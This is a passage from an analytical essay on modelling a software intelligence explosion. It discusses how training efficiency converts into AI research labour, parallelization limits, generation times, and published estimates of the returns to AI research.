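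The two goals may be drawing closer together. Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow progress to include much of coding and mathematics, and companies can both sell coding ability and use it in their own research. They also quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A company that relies this heavily on its own models for research has a strong reason to choose models that are good at it. It can also train one model for customers and another for its researchers, though it then has to pay for both. I therefore expect the difference between revenue and research value to weaken the third premise but not overturn it.

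### Pricing a better system in copies

If the choice between copies and capability cannot guarantee an η of 1, a modeller has to estimate how useful a more capable system is compared with extra copies. Davidson and Houlden ask how many doublings in the number of parallel copies would be as useful as one doubling of training efficiency used to train a more capable model. Small-scale machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings, or 3.2 times as many copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5, or 5.7 times as many. Davidson and Houlden put more weight on the experiments and settle on 2 doublings, or four times as many copies.

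Each figure is the sum of two parts. The first, called N, is the number of times that output per unit of running compute doubles when a company trains a model with twice the effective compute. The second is always 0.5, because the company can also run the model with √2 times less compute. Subtracting 0.5 from each figure gives an N of about 1.2 in the experiments and 2.0 in the productivity studies.

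The extra half probably comes from the Chinchilla rule. Under that rule, a company that doubles its effective compute by buying chips should make its model √2 times larger, so each copy takes more compute to run. Better algorithms give the same ability without the larger model or the extra compute needed to run it. The half depends on the rule holding for future systems, and it makes up nearly a third of the lower figure. Without it, the estimate of η from the machine-learning experiments would be only a little above 1.

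Both kinds of evidence are very indirect. Toy experiments involve far simpler tasks than AI research. Differences in productivity between people do not come from training compute, so someone has to guess how much training compute corresponds to a given difference. Davidson and Houlden also assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving capabilities as much as it has in the past. They call this assumption arguably aggressive, since companies may have to use a lot of computing power to produce good training data.

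Setting η to 2 has a large effect on their forecast. After several other adjustments, their median for the returns to research, measured in copies, is 1.2, so progress initially accelerates. The later adjustments are roughly proportional, so an η of 1 would have halved the result to about 0.6, and progress would slow down from the start. With an η of 1.7, the result would be almost exactly 1.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, first reached a lower exponent, 1.1, by considering what else the researchers could have done with their time. Greenblatt guessed that making an existing system cheaper to run is somewhat easier than improving training, so the effort needed to double training efficiency could instead cut running costs by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.38.

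The next step is to convert cheaper running into labour. Suppose that running costs fall by a factor of b and that each copy becomes v times faster. The same chips then do b times as much work in total, divided among b/v times as many copies. Greenblatt counts extra speed in full but raises the number of copies to the power 0.7, because researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way. Labour therefore rises by a factor of

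(b/v)^0.7 × v = b^0.7 × v^0.3

Smaller models are usually faster because they have fewer layers to run in sequence. If a model's size grows with the cube of its number of layers, v is the cube root of b, and the formula reduces to b^0.8. A training gain of g makes b equal to g^1.25, so the exponent on g is 1.25 × 0.8, or exactly 1, which Greenblatt calls a coincidence. The last 0.1 allows for work aimed directly at speed or at the quality of each token, and Greenblatt had no principled way to estimate it.

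The result depends heavily on the 1.25. Greenblatt considered anything from 0.5 to 2 plausible for this value, which gives an exponent between 0.4 and 1.6 before the final allowance. Greenblatt was still fairly confident that the true figure is not much below 1, partly because a company that struggled to cut running costs would work on the quality of its models instead. This is the "at least" argument again, and it helps only if quality improvements are worth enough, which is the point in question.

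Greenblatt's 1.1 and Davidson's 2 are also in different units. Greenblatt measures labour by how much faster the same employees would have to work, so the figure already includes the losses from working in parallel. Davidson counts parallel copies before those losses, as the definition of η requires. With Greenblatt's penalty of 0.7, an exponent of 1.1 in speed is equivalent to 1.1/0.7, or about 1.6, in copies, which is closer to Davidson's 2. A modeller who uses the 1.1 as η and then sets λ below 1 subtracts the parallel losses twice.

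After seeing Davidson's figures, Greenblatt moved towards a squared relation, in which doubling training efficiency quadruples AI labour. Greenblatt said the earlier estimate had not properly accounted for improving capabilities. The two now agree, but this adds no new evidence because the change rests on Davidson's numbers. An exponent of 2 when labour is measured in copies is equivalent to only 1.4 when it is measured in speed.

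### A check from training and running compute

Cunningham and colleagues supply the parts for another estimate, though they do not put them together in this way. They write effective AI labour as

C^γ × K

where C is now the capability of the AI system, K is the computing power that runs it, and γ is the percentage rise in labour from a one percent rise in capability. To measure C they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for comparing AI models, and count each extra point as multiplying C by e, or about 2.72. On this scale they take γ to be between 0.15 and 0.3, and they find that a one percent rise in training efficiency raises C by about 6.5%.

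With K fixed, the passthrough exponent for training efficiency is the product of the two elasticities:

η = 6.5 × γ

This gives a range of 0.98 to 1.95, or about 1 to 2. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the index, and each point is equivalent to having 16% to 35% more copies. Cunningham and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this estimate a company would need 16% to 35% more copies of the older model to do the work of the newer one.

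The 6.5 looks large only because of the scale. If each point multiplied C by a smaller number, the 6.5 would shrink, γ would grow to match, and η would stay the same.

The range fits Davidson's and Greenblatt's figures well, but the evidence behind it is weak. The values of γ come from a 2023 Epoch AI report by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson on how much extra running compute makes up for less training. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimate is out of date, and that γ comes from dividing the results of two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

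That division also makes the check less independent than it appears. Dividing 1 and 2 by 6.5 gives 0.15 and 0.31, almost exactly the stated range for γ. Multiplying by 6.5 therefore seems only to undo the earlier division and recover the original trade-off, in which ten times more training compute is worth between ten and a hundred times more running compute. The capabilities index then cancels out, so the estimate of η is no more reliable than the 2023 figures.

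Those figures predate reasoning models, which can improve their answers by thinking for much longer. If extra running compute has become a better substitute for training compute, a company needs less of it to match a better model, and η is lower than the old figures imply. The figures also describe the trade-off between the two on particular tasks, and research may differ from those tasks. Even if they were right about that trade-off, they would give the right η only if algorithmic progress raises capability the same way extra training compute does, which is doubtful for methods that work only at large scale.

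### Whether one exponent can hold over a long run

Chan and colleagues avoid choosing among these numbers by making a "potentially questionable" linear assumption for capability gains. Their estimate of a tenfold faster pace relies on this assumption because the calculation starts from a 4.5-month doubling time for training efficiency. They add, however, that running efficiency may be growing even faster.

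They think the linear assumption could be too low, because even very many mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. Most of the estimates above also suggest that η is at least 1. But those estimates cover a single doubling or a modest change in compute, while a software intelligence explosion could involve twenty doublings.

Davidson and Houlden report another of Greenblatt's estimates, which can be used to test the exponent η over that range. Greenblatt guesses that a million-fold increase in effective compute, or about twenty doublings, might allow a company to run 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. With chips fixed, the whole increase has to come from software. The extra copies and speed multiply labour by 4,000. If η is 1, labour has to rise a million-fold, so greater ability must multiply it by a further 250. If η is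 2, labour has to rise by a factor of a trillion, so each new researcher must do the work of 250 million old ones running at the same speed.

Davidson and Houlden describe the improvement in ability as about three times the gap between a median and a top expert at a leading AI company. If each such gap multiplies a researcher's worth by the same factor, a top expert must be worth about 6 median experts for η to be 1, about 63 for η to be 1.5, and about 630 for η to be 2.

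## Allowing for researchers who work in parallel

The extra labour from better software speeds up research by an amount that depends on the labour exponent, λ. Modellers sometimes set λ to one as well.

A manufacturer who doubles the number of workers, machines and buildings can make at least twice as many goods, because the second factory can copy the first. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling the inputs to research may not double its output. If two teams write the same paper, the second copy is worth almost nothing, since everyone can already use the first. Extra researchers help only if someone can split the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Some of those tasks also have to wait for others, because nobody can learn from an experiment until it has finished.

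Modellers who allow for parallel work have little evidence for the value of λ they pick. Forethought's Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 and say they are not aware of good evidence about it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75. Greenblatt takes 0.7 from Davidson's earlier takeoff model. With that value, a company that grows from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 gets 1.62 times as much done (2^0.7), as if the original 1,000 had started working 62% faster. Ten times the staff gets 5 times as much done, and a thousand times the staff gets 126 times as much done.

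Davidson at one point preferred an exponent of 0.4. Greenblatt objected that 1,000 researchers would then achieve only as much as one researcher working 16 times as fast, which seemed implausible. But Greenblatt found 0.4 fairly reasonable for a smaller comparison, in which 1,000 researchers match 100 who work 2.5 times as fast. Greenblatt also suspected that Davidson's figure accounted for the shortage of computing power for experiments, which is a separate limit. One exponent may not fit both modest and enormous increases in the number of researchers.

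### Why a modeller can set λ to one

Setting λ to 1 can still be sensible, because λ cannot be estimated from steady growth alone. On a steady path, the software level A grows λ/β times as fast as the workforce. Suppose the workforce has grown 10% a year and software 20%, so r is 2. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.5 fits these figures, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.25. In the second pair, extra researchers add less, but progress also gets harder more slowly, and the two effects cancel. To separate λ from β, a modeller would need data from periods when the workforce suddenly grew faster or slower. Without such data, the modeller can fix λ at 1 and let β equal 1/r, which economists call a normalisation.

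To see what this choice affects, replace β with λ/r in the exponent that governs the growth rate after full automation:

λη − β = λ(η − 1/r)

Progress speeds up or slows down depending on the sign of the bracket, which contains only η and r. The parameter λ multiplies the bracket, so λ determines how quickly the pace changes. It also determines how much a sudden jump in labour speeds up progress.

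| | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 2 | 2 |
| η needed for acceleration | above 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Effect of 100 times more labour overnight | 100 times faster | 10 times faster |
| Length of each doubling of A, compared with the last (η = 1) | 71% | 84% |
| Doublings of A before the pace doubles (η = 1) | 2 | 4 |

Modellers therefore need λ to estimate dates, but not to tell whether an explosion is possible. With a λ of 1.40, Chan and colleagues estimate that reaching a tenfold faster pace would take about 17 months. With r unchanged, their method would give about 23 months if λ were 1 and about 37 if it were 0.6.

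Davidson and Houlden use a parameter p in place of λ. It is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when a company instantly doubles its parallel labour. They multiply their λ of 0.6 by 0.5, the share of software progress they attribute to research labour rather than experimental compute, and get a median p of 0.3, with a range from 0.15 to 0.6. Each doubling of software then changes the length of the next one by a factor of

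2^(p(1/r − 1))

This is the same relation as before, with η set to 1 and p in place of λ. Their r also includes the share of 0.5. At their median r of 1.2, each doubling of software takes 3.4% less time than the last. If r stayed at 1.2, the pace would double after 20 doublings. That would take 10 doublings if p were 0.6 and 40 if p were 0.15.

In their simulations, Davidson and Houlden draw p and r at random and calculate β from them. Although β is the more basic quantity, they say they do this because their best evidence, the growth rates of research inputs and software, is about r. If that evidence points to an r of 2, a high p requires a high β. Drawing p and β independently would produce many combinations that contradict the historical record.

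### More copies or faster copies

A gain in efficiency can let a company run more AI researchers or run each one faster. Extra speed helps more when λ is below 1, because a researcher who works twice as fast doesn't have to coordinate with a second one and finishes sequential tasks in half the time.

Davidson and Houlden treat the number of researchers and their speed separately when they estimate how much full automation would initially speed up progress. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They halve the exponents on both factors to account for experiments. The extra copies then make software progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast, and the extra speed makes it 30^0.5, or 5.5, times as fast. Multiplied together, these make progress about 15 times as fast. The same 900-fold increase in labour would speed up progress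 less than 8-fold if it all came from copies and 30-fold if it all came from speed.

This also affects η. If λ is 0.6 and we ignore experiments, one percent more copies makes progress 0.6% faster, while one percent more speed makes it 1% faster, which is as good as 1.67% more copies. If a company took all its efficiency gains as speed, a modeller who counts labour in copies should set η to 1/λ, or 1.67. The identity L = CA gives an η of 1 only because it assumes the company takes every gain as copies.

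A company with a fixed supply of chips probably can't use all of an efficiency gain to make its AI researchers faster. Greenblatt's rough rule is that speed rises with the cube root of the fall in running costs, so an eightfold gain gives four times as many copies, each twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, η is then 1.14.

Normalising λ to 1 is therefore less harmless than the algebra suggests. In a model with λ fixed at 1, a faster researcher and an extra researcher count the same. This causes no problem if future labour grows as past labour did, by adding people. But if r is 0.8 and the true λ is 0.6, then β is 0.75, and the result depends on what efficiency gains add. If they add copies, λη is 0.6, which is below β, and progress slows down. If they add only speed, λη is 1, which is above β, and progress accelerates. A modeller who had normalised λ to 1 and set η to 1 would have ruled out the explosion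 in both cases.

### A ceiling on parallel work

The power law gives strange answers when labour rises very suddenly. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, and the estimate that Chan and colleagues make for OpenAI's chips is 20 million AI ones. Going from 2,000 to 20 million is a 10,000-fold increase. With λ at 1, the company would make a year's progress every 53 minutes. With λ at 0.6 it would take about a day and a half, and with the 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use, less than a minute and a half. (They don't apply such a jump. Their calculation starts from today's pace.)

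Trammell argues that the power law itself is the problem, because for any λ above zero it implies that a company could reach any speed of progress by adding enough researchers. At a robot factory trying to cut its production costs, for example, no number of today's engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could run many of those tests at once.

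A simulator of this kind is an example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology: the tools and methods for dividing research, carrying it out, coordinating it and combining the results. Another example is Anthropic's work on teams of AI agents. In the model, which comes from Trammell's paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, effective research input is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the technology for using them in parallel. If P is the largest amount of labour that present methods can use at once, a simple version is

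growth rate of A = δ × min(L, P)^λ / A^β

where min(L, P) means the smaller of the two. Even unlimited AI labour cannot push the growth rate above δP^λ/A^β. To go faster, the company has to raise P, which is itself a research problem.

Trammell distinguishes three outcomes. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs, the usual conclusion about an explosion holds. If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

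In the simple version, each one percent rise in A raises P by ψ percent. Once there are more researchers than the company can use, ψ replaces η, and progress accelerates only if ψr is above 1. With r at 2, a ψ of 0.8 gives a slower explosion than an η of 1 would, and a ψ of 0.5 gives steady exponential growth.

A higher η then mainly makes the ceiling matter sooner. If a company can at first use 100 times as many researchers as it has, and ψ is 0.5, the workforce catches up with the ceiling after about 13 doublings of A when η is 1, and after just over 4 when η is 2. Once it has caught up, extra copies add nothing, and growth at any given level of A is the same in both cases.

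Trammell argues that no number of chips would let a company remove the ceiling by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result. A model with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) has at least 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, even if each parameter can take only two values. Storing them all with today's technology would need a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose their experiments, and they learn which ones to choose from earlier results. Each training run also contains computations that must wait for others, and additional chips allow more runs side by side without shortening any of them.

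Coordination may be easier for AI researchers than for human ones. New copies can start with everything the old ones know, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in the number of researchers a company can use. But copies of one model share its biases, so they are more likely to duplicate each other's ideas. Trammell calls the current lack of variety a severe limitation, though developers should eventually be able to train more varied teams.

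Meta's research agents in *AIRA₂* (2026) are a small example of parallel research. They send experiments to a pool of processors, and the number they complete rises in proportion to the size of the pool. Progress need not rise in the same proportion. *AIRA₂* describes a known problem in which agents that pick the attempt with the best validation score get worse results the longer they search, because they pick attempts that scored well by luck. Meta made the scoring more reliable to address this.

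Past growth rates are little guide to the ceiling. In Trammell's view, methods for working together have usually improved fast enough that progress was limited mainly by a shortage of researchers, so the ceiling rarely mattered. If AI software has improved faster than research inputs have grown, the usual model predicts an explosion on fixed inputs, but Trammell's leaves the question open. Neither model would predict an explosion if software had improved more slowly than inputs grew.

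*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a gentler alternative to a fixed ceiling, in which AI researchers first take on the tasks that are easiest to split up, so λ falls as their numbers grow. This would fit Greenblatt's view that a λ of 0.4 seems reasonable for going from 100 researchers to 1,000 but too low for going from one to 1,000. Nobody has measured how λ changes over such a range.

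Trammell proposes an experiment to measure how much effort is lost to duplication when researchers work in parallel. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. They could then see the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that size changes with better coordination tools. The hard part is distinguishing the effect of duplication from the growing difficulty of the problem, since a larger group also uses up the easy improvements sooner.

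### How long one round of improvement takes

The equations so far also assume that each tiny gain in software adds to the workforce at once. In reality, someone has to find the improvement, build it in and put the new system to work. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

An extreme case shows the difference it makes. Let λ and η be 1 and β be 0, with units chosen so that the growth rate of A equals A. If A starts at 1 and time is measured in months, A reaches infinity after exactly one month in the continuous equation. Now suppose that each round takes a month and the whole gain, still A², arrives at the end. A then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, reaching about 3.3 million after five months. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A never becomes infinite.

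A curve that rises to infinity at a particular date has a vertical asymptote. Ord proves that a process made of separate rounds can have one only if it completes infinitely many rounds before that date, since a finite number of finite gains adds up to something finite. The generation time therefore has to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Rounds that keep halving, lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a month and so on, all fit into two months, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a month and so on don't fit into any finite period, although they also shrink towards zero. The only other requirement is that A keeps growing without limit, and even a small gain per round is enough for that.

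Doubling times can't replace generation times. In the monthly example, the software doubled once in the first month and about 11 times in the fifth, so its doubling time fell below three days, but its generation time stayed at a month. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

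Few people expect infinite progress anyway, so generation time matters in practice because of what happens when it stops shrinking. Ord thinks it plausible that each round would then improve the software by a roughly constant proportion, which gives steady exponential growth. Suppose each round makes the software 1.5 times better, and automation cuts a round from six months to a minimum of one month. Growth would accelerate from 2.25-fold a year to about 130-fold a year, then stay at that rate until the software nears its limits.

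The obvious candidate for a lower limit is the main training run, which can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues reply that developers can improve the same model repeatedly after its main training, and that more efficient training methods let a new model reach a given ability sooner, though they say it is unclear how far either approach can go. Ord doubts that the shortest loops can achieve much on their own. An agent can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions, in seconds, but if the model never changes, the improvements probably run out quickly. Developers can also adjust the model's parameters without training it from scratch. Those improvements should continue for longer, though Davidson and Houlden warn that diminishing returns could be strong while the underlying model stays the same.

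Davidson and Houlden also test a version of their model in which the company does retrain from scratch. Each time the pace of progress doubles, the length of a training run has to halve, which uses up one doubling of software. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after every 5 doublings of software, it now doubles after every 6. The change moves their main probabilities by no more than two percentage points. But this version lets training runs become as short as the pace requires, so it doesn't test Ord's point about a lower limit. When progress is eight times as fast, a three-month run has to take about 11 days, and when progress is thirty times as fast, it has to take three days.

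## Estimating the returns to research in matching units

Progress on a fixed stock of chips speeds up only while η times r is above 1, however short each round of improvement becomes. A forecast therefore needs a value for r, the returns to research. Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast some kind of software has become more efficient with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. The estimate applies only to the kind of efficiency they measured. For AI systems, they have nearly always measured training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on running efficiency.

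### Dividing one growth rate by another

The usual estimate comes from the steady path in Jones's law, on which λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of L

The growth rates are logarithmic, so a quantity that doubles every year has a rate of ln 2, or 0.69. Doubling times can be used instead. If research effort doubles every 18 months and efficiency every 12, r is 18/12, or 1.5.

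Forethought applies this to computer algorithms of all kinds. Over several decades, the median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on problems with large datasets, which is a logarithmic rate of 0.25. There is no count of the people who improved these algorithms, so Forethought uses two proxies. The number of American computer programmers rose about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and the number of bachelor's degrees in computer science rose about 25-fold. The logarithmic rates are 0.056 and 0.073 a year, so r is 4.4 with programmers and 3.4 with degrees. Forethought settles on about 4 but advises readers to treat this estimate especially cautiously. Most programmers never improve a basic algorithm, and there is no particular reason to think the number who do grew at the same rate.

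The formula also requires both growth rates to be steady and to cover the same period. When a workforce suddenly starts growing faster, efficiency growth takes time to rise, and an estimate made in the meantime will be too low.

### The published estimates

The best data come from chess. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test each proposed change and record how much each accepted change adds to the program's Elo score, a rating of playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have improved play by the same amount. This gave them a detailed history of running efficiency, which they compared with the number of tests. They estimate r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is only a little more than one standard error below 1.

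For the other fields, which were image recognition, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical solver, Epoch AI had only average rates of improvement over several years. It counted the authors who published relevant papers, started from deliberately vague assumptions about λ and β, and updated those assumptions on a single data point. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody can test how well a model fits one point, so it gives more weight to the chess result, although chess is further from modern AI than image recognition is.

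Anson Ho, who co-wrote that work, and Parker Whitfill produced newer estimates in 2025 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues use these estimates, which also come from counts of authors.

| Work | Field | Efficiency measured | Research effort | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | Running | Tests | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
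| Erdil and colleagues | Image recognition | Training | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Experience needed | Authors | 1.6 | wide |
| Erdil and colleagues | Logic solvers | Running | Authors | 3.5 | wide |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | Running | Authors | 1.1 | wide |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | Training | Authors | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
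| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Training | Authors | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Training | Authors | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Forethought | All algorithms | Running | Programmers, degrees | about 4 | none given |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software | Equivalent copies | Authors, then adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, efficiency only | Running | Authors, then adjustments | about 1 to 2 | none given |

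The intervals are not all of the same kind. The one for chess is a 95% interval that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* constructs from the standard error. Those for image recognition and for Ho and Whitfill's other fields cover 90%. Davidson and Houlden simply took values three times lower and three times higher than their median. (They also list the 1.6 under logic solvers and the 3.5 under "problem solvers", which seems to be a labelling slip.)

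Returns to research seem unusually high in software. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found an r of about 0.32, and Erdil and colleagues got 0.25 when they repeated the calculation. But among the statistical estimates for AI, only the one for language models has an interval entirely above 1, and that estimate is for training efficiency.

These data determine only the ratio of λ to β, so the separate values mean little. Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40, an average across Ho and Whitfill's three fields, implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so each researcher becomes more productive as others join. This is above the usual limit of 1, and with so little data it more likely reflects the method's starting assumptions than a real productivity gain from adding researchers. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.72 gives the same r.

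### Who counts as a researcher

An author count can miss most researchers and still give the right r, as long as the number it misses grows at the same rate as the number it includes. Suppose that efficiency in some field doubles every year and the number of authors in the field doubles every 8 months. The estimate of r is then 8/12, or 0.67. If the field also depends on ideas from neighbouring fields, and the combined workforce doubles only every 16 months, the correct value is 16/12, or 1.33. A modeller who used the narrow count would then predict a slowdown when the broad count implies an explosion.

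Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have no clean way to draw this boundary. A narrow definition leaves out people whose ideas the field uses. Language models, for example, depend on a way of connecting layers that researchers developed for image recognition. A broad definition includes many people whose work is unrelated to the field.

Forethought explains that the count for image recognition covers authors whose papers touch on both computer vision and deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. A vision researcher who switched to deep learning in 2014 would therefore be counted as a new researcher, even if the number of people working on vision had not changed. This makes research effort seem to grow faster than it did, so the estimate of r is too low. Leaving out engineers at AI companies who never publish causes the opposite error if their number has grown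 faster than the number of authors. The authors' average quality may also have changed.

Counting employees instead does not solve the problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites growth in staff at the leading AI companies of roughly 140% a year since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by about 23% a year. If the training efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months, which is the estimate that the same paper uses, r is 1.1 with company staff and 4.8 with sector staff. Company staff are the better match for work that only these companies can do, but the companies also use ideas from everyone else. (Counting experimental compute as an input as well, as Ho and Whitfill did in a separate calculation for OpenAI, lowers r.)

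### When training and running efficiency do not match

The statistical estimates for AI systems do not measure running efficiency, so a modeller who checks only whether r is above 1 is assuming that η is 1. Progress in the model accelerates only if η is above 1/r, which is 0.53 for Ho and Whitfill's language model estimate and 0.79 for their image recognition estimate. If the company used better training methods only to make its models smaller, and η were 0.5 as the Chinchilla rule implies, the language model estimate would fall to 0.95, just below the 1 needed for acceleration.

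Forethought defends the assumption by citing OpenAI's finding that training and running efficiency had similar doubling times in image recognition. Those doubling times would turn an r of 1.4 for training into about 1.5 for running. But they come from one task in the 2010s, and OpenAI's running figure covers only the first five of the seven years that its training figure covers.

Davidson and Houlden try to match the units in their efficiency-only variant, which leaves out any benefit from more capable systems. They start from the 1.4 for image recognition and lower it to about 1, because the Chinchilla rule could reduce it by up to half. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for methods, applied after the main training, that reduce the compute needed to run a model. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, delete unneeded parameters, store numbers at lower precision,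 send easy tasks to smaller models, or save results so that an agent does not have to process the same text twice. These savings are real, but the size of the increase is a judgement, and it determines whether the result is about 1 or well above it.

### How fast running costs fall

Prices are a more direct measure. If the price of answers of the same quality has fallen by two thirds in a year, the computing power needed to produce them has probably fallen too, though not necessarily by the same proportion.

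In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate how much of the fall in price came from better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports their results. They looked at the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering, using models anyone can download and run. Hardware improved about 1.3-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, better algorithms cut the price a further 3.22-fold a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75). The rate depended strongly on which score they chose.

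Other estimates are much higher, but they include more than algorithms. Chan and colleagues cite a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, which comes from 2025 work on prices by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, from September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Dividing each figure by 1.3 roughly allows for hardware. The last column below then shows r with staff growing about 2.4-fold a year, the rate *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adopts for leading companies.

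| Measure | Fall per year | Fall per year without hardware | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, science test | about 4.2-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 13-fold | 10-fold | 2.7 |
| Cottier and colleagues, slowest | 9-fold | 6.9-fold | 2.2 |
| Cottier and colleagues, fastest | 900-fold | about 690-fold | 7.6 |

Only the first row tries to measure algorithms alone. The others still include changes in profit margins, since a company can halve its price to win customers without making its model any cheaper to run. This should be less of a problem for models that anyone can download, because many firms can offer the same model and compete on price.

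Extra training can also reduce the compute a model needs to run, without any new algorithm. Developers can train a small model on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, or have it learn from a large model that took much more compute to train. According to the Epoch AI report by Villalobos and Atkinson, developers can cut running compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more training compute. The training compute of leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year. If developers had used all of that growth to reduce running compute, it could have fallen between 2.1-fold and 4.5-fold a year without better algorithms. They used much of the growth to make models more capable instead, so the actual contribution is smaller. With a fixed stock of chips, these savings run out, because extra training takes chips away from running models. Correcting for hardware prices does not remove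 the effect of extra training, so even the 3.22 may include some of it.

The first row therefore gives the best estimate in matching units, but it is imprecise. The 90% interval for the price trend alone implies an r between 0.5 and 2.2. The price data cover only a few models from April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff figures start in 2022. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* averages the price trend with three estimates of training efficiency, which lowers its own figure to 1.07.

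A clear advantage of using running costs is that the "at least one percent" argument works for them, though it fails for training efficiency. The measured fall in running costs therefore sets a minimum for the rise in labour, but only if the tests resemble research. This condition matters because Cottier and colleagues found that the fall varied a hundredfold across tests and performance levels.

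A modeller also shouldn't add the fall in running costs to the gain in training efficiency, because that would count some improvements twice. Better training methods are one reason a small model, which costs less to run, can now reach last year's score.

### Gains that depend on scale

Past estimates of r come from years when companies' computing power was growing, whereas a software intelligence explosion takes place on a fixed stock of chips. This difference matters because an algorithm's benefit can depend on how much computing power a developer uses with it.

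Suppose a new training method cuts the computing power needed to a half for small models, a quarter for models a thousand times larger, and an eighth for models a million times larger. A company that adopts the method and then scales up from the small models to the largest will see its measured efficiency gain rise from 2-fold to 8-fold. Its researchers made one discovery, and the rise from 2-fold to 8-fold came from buying chips. Dividing the whole gain by the growth in researchers therefore overstates the researchers' contribution.

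In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and projected the differences to the largest training runs. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with scale supplied a factor of about 2,700, and improvements that help equally at any scale supplied the remaining factor of about 2.6, or about 9% a year. If staff grew 2.4-fold a year, that 9% would give an r of 0.1.

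That would rule out an explosion unless η were around 10, but it is too pessimistic as a forecast of progress with a fixed number of chips. A company that stops buying chips in 2027 will still have an enormous number of them. If its researchers then discover a method that helps mainly at large scale, the company gets the full benefit at its existing scale and loses only the further benefit that growth would have brought. The 2.6 describes improvements that would help even the smallest developer, whereas leading AI companies already operate at large scale.

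How much to lower r depends on whether researchers could have found the large-scale methods without a growing supply of chips. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware let researchers explore more complex ideas. Davidson and Houlden suggest that researchers may have been making the easy improvements at each new scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would not reach new scales and the easy improvements would run out.

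Davidson and Houlden estimate the size of this effect by comparing two studies of image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI held the level of performance fixed, which limits the benefit of growing scale, and found a doubling time of 16 months. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply r by 9/16. The computing power needed to reach OpenAI's fixed level of performance fell as algorithms improved, so its study doesn't quite test progress on fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden think progress at a constant scale might be slightly faster. Multiplying Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models by the same factor would give 1.06.

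Chan and colleagues agree that rising computing power probably biases existing estimates upwards, but they don't estimate by how much. The 9/16 figure comes from one comparison between two studies of an older field, but it better matches the situation of a company with a large, fixed stock of chips than the 2.6-fold figure does.

### Gains that the estimates leave out

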